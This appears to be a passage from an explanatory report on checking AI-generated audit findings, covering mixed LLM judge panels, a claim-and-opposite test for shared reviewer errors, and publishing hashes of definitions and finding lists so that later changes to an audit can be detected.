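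A better reason to use mixed panels is that they reduce favouritism, as Pombal's team found. But they can still judge poorly. The four-family panel that Awuni and colleagues tested matched the agreed verdict of two human raters on only 57.1% of the items. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 90% of the independent information that nine did, so the money for the other four would be better spent on human verdicts or tests.

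Gorbett and colleagues also propose an easy check for shared errors that needs no ground truth. The checker asks each reviewer separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both reviewers accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. It can't expose the rest, in which at least one reviewer accepts the false claim and consistently rejects the true one.

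### Published commitments

A checker can also use a hash to make it harder for anyone, including the checker, to change the audit afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Nobody can feasibly work out a detailed report from its hash, but anyone who later receives the report can compute the hash again and see whether even a single character has changed. Anthropic uses hashes in its disclosure ledger to commit to the details of vulnerabilities that it can't yet reveal.

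Publishing a hash of a finding takes very little effort, but it proves only that the text existed by the time outsiders saw the hash. Anthropic takes its commitment dates from its own records and notes that they can be earlier than the date it computed or listed the hash. A commitment also doesn't show that a finding is true, and a company could leave its worst findings off the list.

For an ordinary audit, before anyone judges a finding, the checker should publish hashes of the definitions, the AI's complete list of findings with its ratings, and the method for drawing the sample. If the checker later drops a lens that did badly or redefines "critical", anyone can detect the change by comparing the published texts with their hashes.
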